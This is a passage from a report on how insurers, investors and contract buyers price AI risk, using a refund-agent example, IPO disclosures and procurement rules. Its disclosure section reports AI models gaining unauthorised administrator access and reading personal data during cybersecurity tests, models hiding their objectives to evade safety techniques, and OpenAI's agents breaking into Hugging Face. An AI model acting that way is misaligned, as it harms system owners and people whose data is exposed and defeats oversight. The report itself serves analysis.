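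3. **A federal backstop** for catastrophic losses, which the government would prepare now and introduce later.
4. **Licensed verification organisations** that would check AI systems against measurable standards.

CSIS wants the database first because the other three proposals depend on its data. But the database would have the same gap as existing ones unless companies also reported how much they use AI. The declaration deadline looks more certain to help, because a company that knows it lacks cover can at least look for some. CSIS concedes that the deadline would also prompt some new exclusions, as the Lloyd's rule did for cyber.

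The fourth proposal has made the most progress in law. Connecticut will license up to five verification organisations in a voluntary pilot starting in July 2027. The idea came from the non-profit Fathom, which also paid for the CSIS report. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would remove some conflicts of interest, but verifiers would still depend on fees from the companies they judge.

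Verification could also lower the price of insurance without making an AI system safer. In Connecticut, courts would give weight to a successful verification in lawsuits. A bill in Ohio would go further by having courts presume that the company isn't liable for the kinds of harm the verifier checked. If the travel company's agent passed such a check and kept making the same mistakes, fewer customers would win compensation. The company's insurer could then charge less because customers would bear more of the losses.

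## How investors put AI risk into valuations and lending terms

An insurer can quote a price for the refund agent's risk alone. Investors who buy the travel company's shares or lend it money take on that risk along with everything else about the company, so whatever they charge for it is included in the share price or interest rate and can't be seen separately.

A safety problem changes those figures most directly by lowering the cash that investors expect the company to earn. Suppose the travel company would earn $5 million a year without the agent's losses, and investors want a 10% annual return. If earnings never change, the company is worth $5 million ÷ 10%, or $50 million. An expected loss of $260,000 a year lowers its earnings to $4.74 million and its value to $47.4 million.

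Investors may also require a higher return. At 10.5%, the company is worth $45.1 million, so the extra half a percentage point lowers its value by nearly as much as the losses do. In standard finance theory, the chance that one company's agent will fail doesn't justify a higher return, because an investor with shares in hundreds of companies would hardly notice the loss. The chance of a model failure hitting many of those companies at once would justify one, for the same reason that insurers charge more for accumulation risk.

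A lender earns the same interest however well the company does, so it cares mainly about getting its money back. The $200,000 of everyday losses hardly matters to it, but a faulty update that costs the company $3 million might. Suppose there is a 2% chance of such an update each year, a quarter of these updates would leave the company unable to repay, and the lender would then lose 60% of the loan. The lender's expected annual loss is 2% × 25% × 60%, or 0.3% of the loan. To cover that, it has to raise the credit spread, the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a very safe one, by at least 0.3 percentage points.

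On a $10 million loan, the extra interest costs the company $30,000 a year. Checking 20 conversations a day costs nearly $10,000 a year and would almost certainly catch a faulty update on the first day. The lender could drop the extra interest if the company promised in the loan agreement to do the check, which would save the company about $20,000 a year.

Investors can also refuse to invest. That can ruin a small company that depends on one bank, but it does little to a large one with many other willing investors. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), so anyone who stayed away on safety grounds was easy to replace.

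### Developers and the companies that use their models

Even a $3 million update would cost only 6% of the value of a $50 million travel company. An investor in an AI developer has more at stake, because the model is the main product and one serious failure could affect every customer.

Investors in even the most careful AI developer are also exposed to safety failures at other developers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, that a safety incident "involving any frontier AI" could lead to a backlash and new regulation that hurt its business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

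Investors in companies that use AI need to read contracts as well as test results. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic says it remains unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation that deploys it, and whether contractual limits on liability will hold. The travel company's shareholders bear most of the cost of a faulty update if such a limit holds, but some of that cost moves to the vendor's shareholders if it doesn't.

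### Testing a formula for risk-adjusted value

Tomei and colleagues propose a formula for valuing an AI investment:

risk-adjusted value = expected value − λ × standard deviation

The expected value is the average return across all possible outcomes, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. An investor with a λ of zero considers only the average.

The two invented projects below have the same average and standard deviation, so the formula gives them the same value for any λ.

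| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible results | $10 million or $30 million, equally likely | About $21 million (99% chance) or a loss of about $79.5 million (1% chance) |
| Average | $20 million | $20 million |
| Standard deviation | $10 million | $10 million |
| Risk-adjusted value if λ is 0.5 | $15 million | $15 million |
| Chance of losing money | None | 1% |
| Average of the worst 5% of outcomes | $10 million | $0.9 million |

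A company with $50 million in the bank would survive project A's worst outcome, but project B has a 1% chance of bankrupting it. The formula also treats unexpected gains the same way as unexpected losses. A third project with a 99% chance of returning about $19 million and a 1% chance of returning $119.5 million would get the same score as the other two.

Listing the scenarios shows how the projects differ and helps the investor decide what to ask. If the bad outcome in project B is a faulty model update, the investor can find out how the company tests updates and how quickly it can reverse them. A single measure of tail risk is less helpful. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes in project B is still a small gain, because four-fifths of those outcomes are the usual $21 million. However, scenarios require someone to estimate the 1% probability, and for rare AI failures that estimate is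 mostly judgement.

The formula can even give the more dangerous project a higher value. If limited liability caps the losses of project B's owners at $20 million, their average return rises to $20.6 million and the standard deviation falls to $4.1 million. At a λ of 0.5, the project is worth $18.6 million to them, well above project A. A disaster would still cause the same total loss, but other people would bear $59.5 million of it.

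Tomei and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They say that the expected value leaves out harm to outsiders unless somebody adds it, and that the standard deviation may miss fines and legal liabilities. They also think λ is low when investors are excited about AI, which makes risky projects look attractive. The formula works reasonably well when outcomes cluster evenly around the average, as a large company's everyday refund errors might, but badly for rare disasters, which are the main reason to worry about AI risk.

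### What companies tell their investors

The Conference Board, a business research group, found in 2025 that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in their annual reports, up from 12% in 2023. Damage to reputation was the risk they disclosed most often. The increase shows that companies and their lawyers have become more aware of AI risk, but an investor can't learn much about one company from a warning that most of them give.

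The prospectuses of AI developers are more specific. Before selling shares to the public in June 2026, SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, told investors about allegations that people had used its AI products to make sexual images of others without consent and sexualised images of children. It warned that official inquiries could lead to lawsuits and the loss of some markets, "which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). SpaceX also named the EU's AI Act and the AI safety laws of California and New York as risks to xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

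SpaceX also disclosed that by December it had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok (*SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*). American accounting rules require such a reserve once a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it, so this is a rare case of an AI harm appearing in a company's accounts. But the reserve also covers other lawsuits, and the share due to Grok is unclear. Fortune reported that investors valued SpaceX at $2.5 trillion in its first week of trading, and the whole reserve is about 0.02% of that.

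SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, questioned what SpaceX had left out of its IPO filing about xAI. Among other things, it asked whether SpaceX had considered testing xAI's assets for impairment, a large fall in their value (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*).

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Length is a poor measure of danger, because companies are harder to sue when they have warned investors thoroughly. Jay Ritter, an expert on new listings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

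Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. It also warned that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

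Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Investors should therefore be careful about taking reassurance from a lack of bad news in future filings.

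None of these warnings includes a probability or a dollar amount. By contrast, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and Mills puts its commitments to buy computing power at $750 billion. An analyst can use those figures to model a fall in sales, but has to guess how likely a safety incident is to cause one.

OpenAI has filed a prospectus only confidentially, so outsiders can't make the same comparison. In a statement reported by Fortune, it said it hadn't decided when to go public and that some of what it wants to do is probably easier as a private company.

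### How to tell shareholders about extinction

In September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to go public, a researcher named Coxon resigned from the company and accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed the warning and put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said the risk from current models was low and that he was concerned about AI systems that help build ever more capable successors (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

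The public argument left Anthropic's lawyers to work out how to describe the danger of extinction in the company's risk factors. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) offered mock risk factors, including a "Calamity Calibration Committee" of the board. The State of AI, a website, argued that because risk factors exist to warn people that they might lose money, a warning of extinction is either the most important one a company has ever filed or a category error. The site expected lawyers to translate the danger into more familiar risks. It also noted that if Anthropic played the danger down, a senior employee would be publicly contradicting the company's own filing.

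In its S-1, Anthropic said that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company did so only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treated most alignment problems as ordinary business matters.

Stating the risk more forcefully might not have changed the price much. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is roughly 1% a year. If investors treated that as a yearly chance of losing everything, they should pay about a tenth less for a share with a steady dividend and a required return of 10% a year. But the risk gives them no financial reason to sell Anthropic and buy shares in a supermarket, because extinction would wipe out both companies.

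A catastrophe short of extinction could lead to lawsuits and new laws that ruin the developer responsible but leave other companies, such as supermarkets, in business. Investors therefore have a reason to estimate that risk, even if they ignore the risk of extinction.

### Do prices respond to safety news?

Researchers usually measure the effect of news on a share price with an event study. They estimate how far the share would have moved with the market on the day of the news, and attribute the rest of its movement to the news. Suppose an AI company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the Nasdaq Composite index. On 5 November 2026 the index fell 5.5%, so the company's shares should have fallen 6.6%. If the company had disclosed a safety incident that day and its shares had fallen 7%, the incident would explain at most 0.4 percentage points of the fall, which is well within a share's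 normal daily movement.

This method is poorly suited to the incidents of 2026. OpenAI and Hugging Face had no publicly traded shares when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had none until 19 November. Instead, a researcher would have to study the share prices of their investors and business partners, and those prices move for many other reasons.

The fall in Anthropic's expected valuation is hard to attribute to a single cause. In August investors projected a value of $2 trillion, but by late October they expected $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). The extinction debate took place between those dates, so safety fears may have contributed, but Anthropic's growth had also slowed. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that news of its third-quarter revenue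 alone lowered its value by about 4%, or $60 billion to $70 billion, which is more than 100 times SpaceX's litigation reserve.

Safety news does not seem to have frightened investors away from Anthropic's listing. On 17 November, the day after California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic estimated a price of $70 to $78 per share (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at just over $97, which implies that Anthropic sold them for about $83, above the estimated range. This evidence is not conclusive, because shares in newly listed companies often rise on their first day and a lawsuit against a competitor might even help Anthropic.

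It would be just as wrong to treat the rise in Anthropic's valuation as a reward for safety, because its revenue was about 14 times as high as a year earlier. That growth would be enough to excite investors in a company with no safety policy. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that a premium valuation would show that the market prefers safety over speed, but growth alone could also produce one. A better test would compare two developers with similar growth and different safety records, though there are too few developers to find such a pair.

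Commercial news has moved prices much more clearly. In June, SoftBank's shares fell 13% in a day after reports that OpenAI, in which it is a large investor, might delay its listing until 2027 (The Decoder). AI shares fell on 5 November in what The Next Web called their biggest sell-off in months. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Political opposition to data centres is partly about harm, but mostly about land, water and electricity, not how AI models behave.

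The best-known fall in share price after an AI error came in February 2023, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google's chatbot Bard had made a mistake about a space telescope in an advertisement. The mistake itself cost Google almost nothing. Investors were probably reacting to what it suggested about Google's chances against Microsoft, which had shown its own AI search engine the day before the fall.

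### Lenders, votes and lawsuits

Rating agencies respond to a company's safety failures when the costs are large enough to threaten its ability to repay debt. The closest precedent for AI comes from cyber risk. In 2019 Moody's lowered its outlook for the credit bureau Equifax from stable to negative, citing the costs of a 2017 data breach. Moody's acted only after these costs appeared in the company's accounts.

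A safety incident that drove away an AI developer's customers could quickly become a problem for its lenders, even if no court ordered the developer to pay anyone. Mills reports that Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage relatively fast, while some of its agreements for computing power require minimum payments whatever the demand. If Anthropic missed certain obligations, that could trigger defaults on others and force it to repay debt early. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, which would give it a cushion.

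SoftBank's lenders are exposed to OpenAI's safety risks more indirectly, because the company that owes them money is SoftBank. Quartz (2026) reports that SoftBank borrowed $40 billion to fund its commitments to OpenAI and has to repay it in March 2027. If a safety incident delayed OpenAI's listing, repayment would be harder, as it would if the listing were delayed for commercial reasons. The lenders therefore have reason to ask OpenAI about its safeguards.

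Shareholders can also vote on how companies handle AI. In 2024, a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines won 37.5% of the votes, a lot for a proposal that management opposed. Outside shareholders have much less influence at Anthropic, where the founders' company holds 50.1% of the general vote and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of the board. This could protect safety spending from impatient investors, but it also means that shareholders who are worried about safety can't force the company to spend more on it.

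Investors have so far sued companies mostly over exaggerated claims about AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has also acted against such claims, and in 2024 it fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for falsely describing their use of AI. A company that hides a known danger could face similar lawsuits once its share price falls. This gives it a reason to disclose the danger, but not necessarily to reduce it.

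### When investors can act on a safety problem

Investors can price a safety problem if the company will bear the loss, if the loss will come while they still own the shares, and if they have enough information to compare the company with others. The lawsuits over Grok's images meet the first two conditions, but investors can't make the comparison because other developers don't publish an equivalent figure and SpaceX doesn't report its own separately.

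The travel company's refund errors also cost it money soon after they happen. But a sizable public company would treat $260,000 a year as too small to mention, so its investors would not hear of the agent, except perhaps after a faulty update. A fall in the share price at that point would come too late to encourage a daily check. A lender is in a better position because it can ask for the company's test results before agreeing to the loan.

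An investor's planned holding period matters most for rare disasters. With a 2% yearly chance of a faulty update, a shareholder who plans to sell after three years has about a 94% chance of avoiding one. In theory, the shareholder should still care about the risk because the next buyer will pay less for a riskier company, but this works only if that buyer can see the risk.

### Owners with shares in everything

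Some investors have reason to care about harm beyond any one company. A pension fund that owns a small part of nearly every listed company can lose more from the damage one company does to the others than it gains from that company's profits. The law professor Madison Condon made this argument about climate change in 2020, and it also applies to AI.

Suppose a developer saves $1 billion by skipping a safeguard, and skipping it adds $3 billion to the expected losses of other listed companies. An investor who owns 1% of the developer and nothing else gains $10 million. A fund that owns 1% of every listed company gains the same amount but can expect to lose $30 million on the others, so it should want the safeguard. Anthropic expects its business to suffer if any AI developer has an incident, so some of those losses would fall on other AI companies in the same fund.

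The argument covers only harm that returns to the fund's portfolio. If the $3 billion of harm fell on households instead of companies, the fund would have no financial reason to object. It might gain from some harms, for example if AI lowered wages and raised profits across its portfolio. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

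Fund managers also have weak incentives to act. In the example, persuading the developer to add the safeguard would save the fund $20 million. A manager who charges 0.05% of assets a year would earn only $10,000 more a year from that, far less than the salary of one analyst who understands AI safety. Every other diversified fund would benefit without paying for the work.

Index funds have the broadest reason to care about AI accidents, but even a determined fund manager may have little say at two of the companies most able to cause them. An index fund can't buy shares in OpenAI while it is private, and it can't outvote the founders at Anthropic.

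## How buyers put AI risk into contracts

A company that buys an AI system can do two things that most shareholders can't. It can test the product before paying for it, and it can settle in the contract who pays when the product fails. For its refund agent, the travel company could proceed in five steps:

1. **Set the use and the worst acceptable loss.** The agent will handle 1,000,000 refund conversations a year. The company decides that it can absorb a loss of $1 million in a bad year, but no more.
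2. **Demand test results on that use.** The company gives each vendor a sample of its own past conversations and its refund rules, then counts the serious errors. A score on a general benchmark is no substitute.
3. **Compare bids by total expected cost.** This is the price plus the losses that the company expects to bear itself.
4. **Allocate the remaining loss.** The company can shift some of it to the vendor, insure some and set money aside for the rest.
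5. **Monitor after the purchase.** The test results describe the agent as it was before the company signed, and the vendor will keep changing it.

### Comparing two bids

Vendor A charges $900,000 a year. Its agent makes a serious error in 0.1% of conversations, and A accepts no liability, so the company bears the whole expected loss of $260,000 estimated earlier. Vendor B charges $1,000,000 a year, but its agent makes a serious error in only 0.03% of conversations, and B covers losses of up to $500,000 a year.

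At 0.03%, the company can expect 15 paid losses a year, which cost $60,000 in total and which B pays for. A faulty update is as likely with B as with A and costs the same $3 million. In a year with one, losses would total $3.06 million, of which B would pay $500,000 and the company $2.56 million. A 2% chance of losing $2.56 million adds about $51,000 to the company's expected cost.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
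|---|---|---|
| Price | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Everyday losses the company bears | $200,000 | Nothing |
| Expected loss from faulty updates | $60,000 | About $51,000 |
| Total expected cost | $1,160,000 | About $1,051,000 |
| Company's losses in a year with a faulty update | $3.2 million | $2.56 million |

B costs about $109,000 less than A in total, but a purchasing department that compared only prices would choose A. Even if B covered no losses, its lower error rate would bring its total to $1,120,000, or $40,000 less than A's. B's promise to cover losses accounts for the other $69,000.

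That promise also protects the company against misleading test results. If each agent handles 3,000 test conversations, there is about a one in five chance that B's agent makes at least as many errors as A's. With 30,000 conversations each, the chance falls below one in 1,000, but checking all 60,000 at two minutes each and $40 an hour would cost $80,000, most of what the company would save by choosing the right agent. If B's true error rate were 0.1%, the company's expected cost would rise by less than $3,000, because B would pay for nearly all the extra errors. Without the promise, that cost would rise by $140,000. A vendor that offers to cover its agent's errors also shows some confidence in its own test results.

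Neither bid keeps the worst loss below $1 million. To do that, the company needs the daily check of 20 conversations, which costs nearly $10,000 a year and limits the damage from a faulty update to about $140,000. B's cover would then be enough for a bad year, and the company could expect to pay about $1,010,000 in total, compared with about $1,113,000 with A.

### What vendors' standard terms promise

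Vendor A's position is much closer to normal practice than Vendor B's. A warranty is a promise that a product will perform as described, and the leading developers promise little about accuracy. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but it doesn't guarantee accurate content. Anthropic provides outputs "as is" under its *Commercial Terms of Service* and requires customers to warn their own users against relying on factual statements without checking them. A travel company that built its agent directly on Claude would have to give passengers that warning before the agent explained the refund rules. The warning might not protect the company from claims, since the tribunal in the Air Canada case held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

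Documentation warranties seem to be rarer for AI than for other software. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that 17% of AI vendors gave one, compared with 42% of ordinary software vendors, in a sample of contracts from the contract-rating platform TermScout. It doesn't give the number of AI contracts in the sample.

The travel company would be better protected by a warranty with a numerical limit, such as a serious error rate of no more than 0.05%. To enforce it, the company would need a much larger sample than its daily check provides. Over 30,000 conversations, an agent that just meets the standard makes about 15 serious errors, and one that errs twice as often makes about 30.

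Some contracts include a service level agreement, which sets targets and gives the buyer credits when the vendor misses them. The targets typically cover availability and response time, so an AI agent could meet them all while giving every customer the wrong refund rule.

**Liability caps** limit what a vendor owes for almost everything else. OpenAI and Anthropic both cap their liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with some exceptions. Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report*, based on 16,140 agreements that companies signed using its free templates, found that 96% of its software subscription contracts capped liability at one times the fees. Companies often keep a template's defaults, so this figure partly reflects how Common Paper wrote the templates.

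A cap of one times the fees would be $900,000 at vendor A's price, compared with B's $500,000. The cap only limits what a vendor might owe, so the company would still have to show that the vendor owed it something. If the contract provides outputs "as is", a wrong promise to a customer in one of them may not breach it. Anthropic's terms also rule out compensation for lost profits and other indirect losses.

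**Indemnities** go further, because the vendor agrees to cover the customer's losses from certain claims. Tomei and colleagues write that AI providers have resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep up sales. OpenAI and Anthropic do exempt their main indemnities from the cap, but those indemnities cover only claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property. CSIS lists what such indemnities leave out, including injury, defamation, employment discrimination, fraud and regulatory penalties. They don't cover the travel company's refund errors either.

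Exclusions narrow even the protection against copyright claims. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) remove it where the customer ignored safety features or combined the output with products not supplied by OpenAI, and they give no indemnity for beta services. An agent nearly always combines a model with other software, such as a booking system. If a court read the exclusion for combined products literally, most customers who use agents could lose this protection. OpenAI also makes customers responsible for the actions and purchases of its own agent features.

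A contract can also require the customer to indemnify the vendor. Under the May 2025 agreement, a business that builds an application on OpenAI's models must cover OpenAI's costs if somebody sues over that application. If a misled passenger sued both the maker of the refund agent and OpenAI, the maker could have to pay OpenAI's costs as well as its own.

**Audit rights** let the buyer check what the vendor does. OpenAI offers a copy of its latest independent audit reports once a year, but these cover security policies and controls, so the travel company couldn't use them to find out how often an agent misstates refund rules. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, recommends negotiating liability together with controls such as audit rights, approval rights and notice of incidents. The travel company could also require its vendor to keep an AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, as long as the vendor shares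 the full audit report too.

**Notice of model changes** bears directly on the company's largest possible loss. OpenAI promises to notify customers when an update materially reduces what a service can do, and gives them five business days to decide whether to end the contract. This helps if a vendor deliberately removes a feature, but not if it releases a faulty update that it believes is an improvement. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) found even less protection in the terms of six generative AI services, all of which allowed the provider to change the service without notice. The study concerns consumers, and businesses can sometimes get better terms.

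Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, argues that buyers need access to the new model and time to test it, as well as notice that the old one will be withdrawn. For the travel company, checking 300 conversations would take ten hours and cost only $400. An agent that errs in a quarter of them would make about 75 mistakes. The company could then refuse the update before it reached any customers, if the contract let it stay on the old version in the meantime.

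**Proof of insurance** shows that a vendor has some cover behind its promises. Common Paper found that only 13% of contracts required insurance. About 7% required errors and omissions cover, the kind most likely to pay for an agent's bad advice, and that share hasn't grown since 2024. Over the same period, vendors began adding clauses that make the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of AI outputs.

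### What an indemnity is worth

Suppose vendor B has 40 customers like the travel company. Its everyday payments to them come to $2.4 million a year, which it can afford on sales of $40 million. A faulty update that hit all 40 at once would leave it owing $500,000 to each, or $20 million in total. If B could raise only $4 million, each customer would get $100,000.

The shortfall adds $8,000 a year to the travel company's expected cost, because such an update is unlikely. But in the year it happens, the company loses $2.96 million instead of $2.56 million, and it may also have to replace a bankrupt vendor. B's promise is least reliable in that year, when the company most needs the money. It is reliable for everyday errors, but the company could have paid for those itself.

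Insurance would solve this only if the policy covered the event. In *AI Insurance Gap*, the law firm Honigman asks what an indemnity is worth when no insurance backs it, now that insurers are excluding AI losses. If B held a $20 million policy that excluded failures of the underlying model, the policy would pay nothing after a faulty update. A certificate of insurance usually proves that a policy exists but doesn't list every exclusion, so the travel company should ask to see the policy wording.

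B can't recover much from its own supplier either. If it pays a developer $4 million a year for access to a model, a cap of 12 months' fees limits its claim to $4 million, even if it can prove that the developer broke the contract. CSIS describes the general result as risk moving from developers to the businesses that use AI, and then to small firms and consumers.

Holding back money is a simpler form of security. If the travel company pays B's fee at the end of each quarter and may deduct unpaid losses from it, the company can cover up to $250,000 of losses without having to recover the money from anyone.

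A misled passenger can still claim against the travel company, whatever B has promised. The parties can't contract out of regulation either. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) points out that they may divide tasks and liability between themselves, but can't change the legal roles the AI Act gives them. Within those limits, the contract matters a great deal. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) summarises a British legal statement that treats the parties' contract as the starting point for most disputes over AI losses.

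### Public buyers

Governments buy enough to set their own contract terms. The current American rules are based on memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It says federal agencies must guard against dependence on a single vendor and stop vendors from training public models on non-public government data without consent. Agencies should also prefer American products and monitor how AI systems perform after purchase.

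The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, has spent 2026 turning such policies into a contract clause. Its first draft, in March, covered model changes and performance standards, and would have overridden vendors' commercial terms (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *AI for Government*). After industry objected, a second draft in June protected trade secrets, capped one kind of liability and gave vendors a chance to fix a breach before losing the contract (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir still had major complaints in August, including about the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

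The final clause took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The GSA adopted it as a deviation from its normal rules, and formal rulemaking will follow. Zava took the idea of an evaluation window from this clause, which gives the buyer notice of model changes, access to the successor model and the right to test it. Those rights help an agency find a faulty model before relying on it, but don't by themselves make the vendor pay if the model is faulty.

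The European Union offers public buyers model clauses for AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses cover AI Act subjects such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy, but leave liability and payment to the rest of the contract, so a city could adopt them in full without settling who pays for a wrong answer. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells calls the March 2025 update minor and says the official commentary gives little help with fitting the clauses into a complete contract. Private companies can also use the clauses, and the Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* recommends them to corporate lawyers as a source of good practice.

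British guidance is mostly advisory. The government's 2020 guidelines on buying AI encourage public bodies to describe the problem they want solved rather than specify a technology, and to avoid lock-in to one supplier. A procurement notice from February 2025 adds optional questions about how bidders use AI. Like the European clauses, this guidance is more useful for the second and fifth steps of the buyer's procedure than for the fourth.

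Tomei and colleagues suggest that governments go further and give vendors that meet set safety benchmarks easier access to contracts. They compare this to the American system that clears a new medical device if it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The comparison doesn't fit AI well, because an updated model can closely resemble its predecessor and still make errors the earlier one didn't, such as misstating refund rules.

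### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A powerful buyer can also use its position for purposes other than safety. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages or prevents military contractors from using its models. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

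The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's actions. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the main designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

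Like the travel company, the Pentagon depends on a product that the vendor can change, and an army has good reason to worry about a supplier that might restrict a system during an operation. But the designation was about who controls Claude, not how often Claude fails, so another buyer or an insurer would learn nothing from it about expected losses. The people whom Anthropic's restrictions were meant to protect, such as Americans who might come under surveillance, had no part in the negotiation.

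The rest of the government kept buying from Anthropic. Wilkinson (2026) reported on 27 October, in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, that federal agencies would get 40% off their usage of Claude with no minimum purchase. The designation shows that refusing a large customer's demands can be expensive for a vendor, whether those demands would make its product safer or remove a safeguard.

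### When buyers can move vendors

A buyer's size helps most when its business matters to the vendor. The travel company provides 2.5% of vendor B's sales, enough for B to consider its requests. The developer of the model behind B's agent may earn billions of dollars, so the travel company's business is negligible to it. Even the GSA had to soften its clause twice, so size alone doesn't guarantee the terms a buyer wants.

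Buyers also need alternative suppliers to have bargaining power. Many companies sell customer service agents, but three developers supply most of the foundation models that businesses use. CSIS says that large companies routinely accept liability terms from these developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because they would otherwise have to do without the most advanced AI. The travel company can therefore negotiate its vendor's promises more easily than the developer's promises to that vendor.

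Buyers have had much more success banning vendors from training AI on their data than making vendors liable for ordinary AI errors. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Common Paper's subscription contracts that prohibited such training rose from under 1% to 14%, and the share with automatic price increases fell from 23% to 13%. The share of contracts with unlimited liability for some claims rose from 1.1% to 10.2% in a year, but those claims mostly concern extremes such as fraud and gross negligence. For ordinary AI errors, vendors' new clauses mostly shift responsibility to the buyer. Vendors have more reason to resist paying for errors, which could cost them a lot, than to resist a training ban, which costs them little per customer.

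Small buyers can partly make up for their size with expertise. A buyer that can show a vendor 30 customer questions its AI answered wrongly has a stronger case than one that asks for "reliable" AI. Few travel companies could justify spending $80,000 on tests to choose between two AI agents, but 40 of them could share the results for $2,000 each and ask both vendors for the same warranty. They would have to agree on what counts as a serious error, and competition law limits how far rivals can negotiate together.

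Strict demands can backfire if only the largest vendors can meet them. Tomei and colleagues warn that the cost of complying with procurement rules keeps new suppliers out. If the 40 travel companies insisted on $20 million of insurance, they would be better protected if a vendor went bankrupt, but only one vendor might be left to bid.

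## Catastrophes that private markets cannot price alone

No AI developer can buy enough insurance to pay for a pandemic that its model helped somebody start, although a vendor of refund agents may be able to buy $20 million of insurance if its customers insist on it. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cover a disaster costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though it would strain them. The Covid-19 pandemic caused more than $10 trillion of health-related losses in the United States alone, over 300 times as much as a $30 billion disaster. A long power grid failure or an AI system that escapes human control could also cost far more than insurers can pay.

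Drawing on conversations with insurers, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* expects a few specialist insurers to offer a single AI developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. It expects no insurer to sell cover much above $500 million. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an insurer can't spread the risk over many customers.

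No insurance policy can cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim. Trout and colleagues suggest insuring smaller risks that are correlated with extinction, which would give somebody a financial reason to control them.

### Charging for near misses

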